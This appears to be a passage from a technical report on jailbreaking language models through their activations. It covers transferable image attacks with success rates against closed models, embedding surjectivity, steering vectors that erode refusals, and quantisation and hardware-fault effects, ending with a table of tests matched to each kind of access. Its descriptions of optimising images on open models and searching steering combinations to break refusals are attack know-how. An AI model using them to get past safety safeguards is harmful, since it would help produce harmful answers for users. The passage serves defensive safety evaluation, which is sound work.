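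As a rough calculation, suppose that a model turns an image of 336 × 336 colour pixels into 576 vectors with 4,096 entries each. The attacker sets 338,688 numbers and the vectors contain about 2.4 million, so small changes to the pixels can move the vectors in at most 14% of the independent directions. If those directions were random, then by the semi-random result, the shortest successful perturbation would be only about 2.6 times the worst-case length. The attacker can't directly change the vectors for the text, but attention carries the effect of the image to later tokens.

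Attack studies usually keep the change to each pixel small so that the image looks normal. This matters if the attacker wants someone else to load the image without noticing the change. A user attacking the model directly can send any image.

Anyone who can supply embeddings has even more freedom. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a transformer of the usual design can produce any final activation from some choice of input embeddings. The central argument is short. Write one part of a layer as

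g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN is layer normalisation. The length of LN(x) is bounded, so f(LN(x)) is never longer than some number M. To reach a target y, we need an x for which x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side sends every point in a ball of radius ‖y‖ + M to a point in the same ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that does this must send some point to itself, and that point is the input we need. Since every part of every layer can reach any target, so can the whole stack.

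As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found embeddings that made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after the model was trained. As in Fort's experiments, they had to know the sentence already. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the embeddings or guarantee that anyone can find them efficiently. It also doesn't apply to text prompts, which can use only the embeddings of real tokens.

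Fort pointed out in 2023 that some retrieval systems already let outsiders influence a model's activations directly. These systems look up documents and insert encoded versions of them next to the prompt's activations, without converting them to tokens. Whoever controls those encodings controls part of the model's internal state. If a system inserts the retrieved passage as ordinary text, the attacker can only choose tokens.

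### Do attacks built on open models work on closed ones?

An attacker can't compute gradients through a closed model, but can optimise an image on an open model and send it to the closed one. In 2024, two research groups independently found that image jailbreaks did not seem to transfer between models, although text jailbreaks did. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to where the attack acts, since two models may respond similarly to text while representing it along quite different directions.

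Suppose one model computes the score w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its activation for input x, and a second computes (Qw)·(Qφ(x)), where Q is a rotation. The two scores are equal for every input, so any attack on x works equally well on both models. But if an attacker adds the first model's worst-case vector to the second model's activation, the effect is only as large as the effect on the first model times the cosine between w and Qw. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, this cosine averages 0.012 in absolute value and has the wrong sign half the time, so the vector affects the second model no more, on average, than a random perturbation of the same size.

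Gupta and colleagues found much the same pattern in experiments on real models, which are not random rotations of each other. They optimised 80 input embeddings to jailbreak one language model, and these mostly had no effect on other models of the same width, except between models with closely aligned representations. By contrast, when they optimised text on two vision-language models and tried it on 14 others, it succeeded up to 100% of the time on some and failed completely on some. On this account, an image behaves more like an activation perturbation than like text, because each model converts it into vectors in its own way.

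Newer image attacks do transfer to closed models, though they work less well there than on the open models used to build them. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) optimised images on the open model Qwen-VL and sent them to three closed models. *Mosaic* (Lan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used three older open models together and also shuffled the words of the request. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built images on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them in autumn 2026 on much newer models. The last column gives each paper's comparison, which is a standard adversarial image for *Seeing No Evil*, the same attack without the optimised image for *Mosaic*, and an image with the harmful request written in it for *Jailbreak Connectivity*.

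| Study | Closed model | Attack success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing No Evil* | GPT-4o | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Lan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.7% | 44.8% |
| Lan and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.0% | 40.4% |
| Lan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.7% | 42.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 41.9% | 17.3% |
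| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% | 19.7% |

The success rates are not comparable between studies. Lan and colleagues ran the attack for up to ten rounds and stopped when their judge rated an answer from the closed model as harmful. Each round gave the judge another chance to mistake a refusal for a harmful answer. The optimised image accounts for 25 to 28 percentage points of their success rate, and word shuffling and the other parts of the attack account for the rest.

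Zhang and colleagues also supplement transfer with small classifiers, which they train to predict how a target model will respond to an image and use to guide the search. On Qwen3-VL-8B itself, with full access, their attack succeeded 84.0% of the time, about twice its rate on the closed models. Their test set, which Lan and colleagues also used, includes financial advice, legal opinions and health questions, where an answer may do little harm. Financial advice and legal opinions had some of the highest success rates on GPT-5.6.

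These results are consistent with Gupta and colleagues, who allow for transfer between models with similar representations. Lan and colleagues likewise found that images worked considerably better on models from the same family as the one used to build them. But the results mean that a developer can't rely on keeping the weights secret, because partial similarity, several open models and some feedback from the target can be enough for an attack to succeed.

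Blocking individual images would also give little protection. Zhang and colleagues took two images that jailbroke Qwen3-VL-8B and tested 21 images on the straight line between them, of which 12 worked. They then optimised a curved path between the same two images, and all 21 points tested on it worked. At least in this case, the harmful images formed a connected region containing unlimited variants.

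### Vectors that customers and operators add

Some services let customers steer a model, for example with the "brand identity" feature that Korznikov and colleagues used to break refusals. The risk depends on what the service accepts. If customers can add any vector, they can search without gradients by measuring the effects of random vectors and combining them. A fixed menu of features limits customers to combinations of those features, but a long menu may restrict them little. Testing one feature at a time would miss the effects of combinations.

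Operators can also weaken their own models by accident. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied an operator who adds a vector to make a model more useful, and an attacker who can send only text. To reduce needless refusals, they made one vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. They made another from formatting instructions to encourage answers in JSON, a standard data format. They tested both vectors on three models with 400 harmful requests.

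In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first vector reduced refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%, but raised compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This isn't very surprising, since the vector is by construction the reverse of a refusal direction. The JSON vector has no obvious connection with safety, yet in Llama-2-7B-Chat it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%, while raising the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

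Steering also made text attacks more effective. One automated attack succeeded on 77% of requests to the unsteered Llama-2 model, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The success rates of two other attacks rose less, but Xiong and colleagues tried those on only 50 requests, so the 4- and 6-point increases with the JSON vector amount to two and three more successes.

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few tokens of the answer, where the output probabilities changed most and where a model normally begins its refusal. A vector that favours an opening bracket makes the model less likely to start with "I can't", and a model that doesn't start by refusing tends not to refuse later in the answer.

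Li and colleagues looked for a more general explanation by steering six models towards traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy, using both plain requests and two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the vector, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, though changes on plain requests were typically below 15 points. The effect was hard to predict from the trait's name. For instance, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

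The vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted safety effects much better. With one of the templates, it explained 85% to 91% of the variance in these effects in five models, but only 2% in the smallest. In the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, the fitted line implies that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raises attack success by 19 points more per unit of steering strength than a vector at right angles to the refusal direction. A cosine of 0.016, roughly that of a random vector, would change attack success by only 3 points per unit.

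Steering vectors made for harmless purposes are neither random nor adversarial. Nobody chose them to break refusal, but they are computed from real activations, which vary mostly along a limited set of directions. This makes them more likely than isotropic noise to overlap with refusal directions. For example, Liu and colleagues found an overlap between sycophancy and refusal directions. Tests with random vectors will therefore tend to underestimate the side effects of steering.

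Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, but this reduced the vectors' average effect on attack success by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The cosine with one refusal direction may predict the damage well because vectors that overlap with it also overlap with other refusal directions. Later layers may also rebuild the removed component.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got better results by learning which direction to remove from the steering vector. Their optimiser looks for a direction whose removal restores the model's usual refusals, but it must keep the steered answers close to those from the original vector and must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The table shows average attack success for three traits and seven test conditions, one of them without a jailbreak.

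| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| With the refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| With the learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On average, the edited vectors had 88% to 113% of the original effect on the trait. The optimisation used only three jailbreak templates, but the improvement extended to three automated attacks that it hadn't used. Much of the reduction in safety caused by steering therefore seems avoidable.

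The optimiser may have changed more than a harmful component of the vectors. In both Qwen models, attack success fell below the level without steering, so the edited vectors must make the models refuse more. On borderline harmless requests, refusals rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vector. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B without either constraint, they rose by 50 points compared with no steering. An operator who uses the method still has to check both whether the model complies with harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones.

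### Rounding, quantisation and hardware faults

Computers also perturb activations by accident. Nobody chooses these errors for their effect on refusal, so a test with random noise is more relevant to them than to any other kind of perturbation. But the test is informative only if the real errors resemble the noise in size and direction.

Ordinary rounding errors are small. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding changes each entry by at most 0.4%, and the norm of the total error is about 0.2% of the activation's norm. These errors are not quite isotropic, since larger entries have larger errors. Rounding occurs at every layer, but dozens of independent errors of this size would add up to only about 1% of the activation's norm.

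Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, causes larger errors. Rounding normally distributed weights, in groups of 128, to 16 evenly spaced values that span each group produces an error with about a tenth of the weights' norm. The resulting error in the layer's output has roughly a tenth of the output's norm. Practical methods differ, so these figures are only a guide to the scale.

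Suppose the combined error has a relative norm of 0.1 and behaves like isotropic noise. Under the flat-boundary model, Korznikov and colleagues' results imply a boundary at a relative norm of 0.02. At that distance, the error would break refusal less than once in 10^30 draws. Only requests within about 0.003 of the boundary would have at least a 5% chance of changing. If quantisation measurably changes how often a model refuses, either many requests lie extremely close to the boundary or the errors do not behave like isotropic noise.

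There are good reasons to doubt that quantisation errors act like random noise. Quantisation changes the weights once, so the resulting perturbation depends on the input and is the same for every user and every repeat of a request. Some methods also choose how to round by minimising the error on sample texts. If those texts include no harmful requests, nothing in the procedure specifically protects the directions that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

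There is little direct evidence on whether quantisation errors resemble isotropic noise or how often they change a refusal. Mishra and colleagues repeated their search on a model with 4-bit weights and again found no prompt that matched the steered activations, but that result is about which activations a prompt can produce, not whether the model still refuses.

An operator can test a quantised model without a theory of the quantisation errors, by sending the same harmful requests to the original and quantised versions and comparing the answers. The main difficulty is sample size. A simple comparison needs about 1,100 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 2% to 4%, so the 100 requests in JailbreakBench are far too few.

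Rounding can also differ between runs of the same model, for example when a server processes the same request alongside different requests from other users. These small differences matter mainly when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. If one token begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, the whole response may change. But a service that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would already answer such a request about half the time, so rounding adds little risk.

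A hardware fault may flip one bit of a stored number. In most positions this has little effect, but flipping the highest exponent bit of a bfloat16 number smaller than 1 multiplies it by about 10^38. If that number is an entry of an activation, the perturbation is enormous and confined to that entry, whereas isotropic noise has moderate length and is spread over all entries. Layer normalisation would then shrink the other entries to almost zero, so the model would probably produce nonsense rather than a fluent harmful answer. A fault in a stored weight can also affect every request until someone reloads the model. The effects of random faults don't show what an attacker could achieve by choosing which bits to flip.

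### Matching the test to the access

The table lists the changes to a model's activations that each kind of access allows and how to test for them. It includes open weights for comparison.

| Access or cause | Reachable perturbations | Robustness that matters | What a random test indicates | More informative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Activations that some sequence of tokens produces | Attackers can't find a prompt that breaks refusal | Very little about prompts | Text attacks adapted to the model, with fine-tuning as a conservative check |
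| Images or audio | A wide range of vectors at the image or audio positions, with indirect effects elsewhere | Attackers can't find a harmful input, even with open models and feedback | Little, since attackers can use gradients | Gradient attacks on the developer's own model, and transfer from several open models |
| Supplied embeddings or retrieved vectors | Any vector the service accepts at those positions | No accepted vector breaks refusal | The failure rate for vectors chosen blindly | Gradient search within the limits the service enforces |
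| Steering by customers | Any permitted vector or combination of features | No permitted setting breaks refusal | The failure rate for customers who don't search | A search over combinations and strengths |
| Steering by the operator | One known vector | The steered model still refuses, including under text attacks | How much damage an arbitrary vector of that length does | The full safety evaluation, repeated with the vector in place |
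| Rounding and quantisation | Mostly small errors that depend on the weights and the input | Real errors rarely change a refusal | A useful failure rate if the noise resembles the errors | The original and quantised models on the same large set of harmful requests |
| Hardware faults | Changes to single numbers, a few of them enormous | Faults rarely cause harmful answers that go unnoticed | Little about rare, very large errors | Random bit flips, with separate counts of refusals, harmful answers and nonsense |
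| Open weights | Any perturbation, and any change to the weights | The model is acceptably safe even without its refusals | Almost nothing about a determined attacker | Fine-tuning and removal of refusals, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities |
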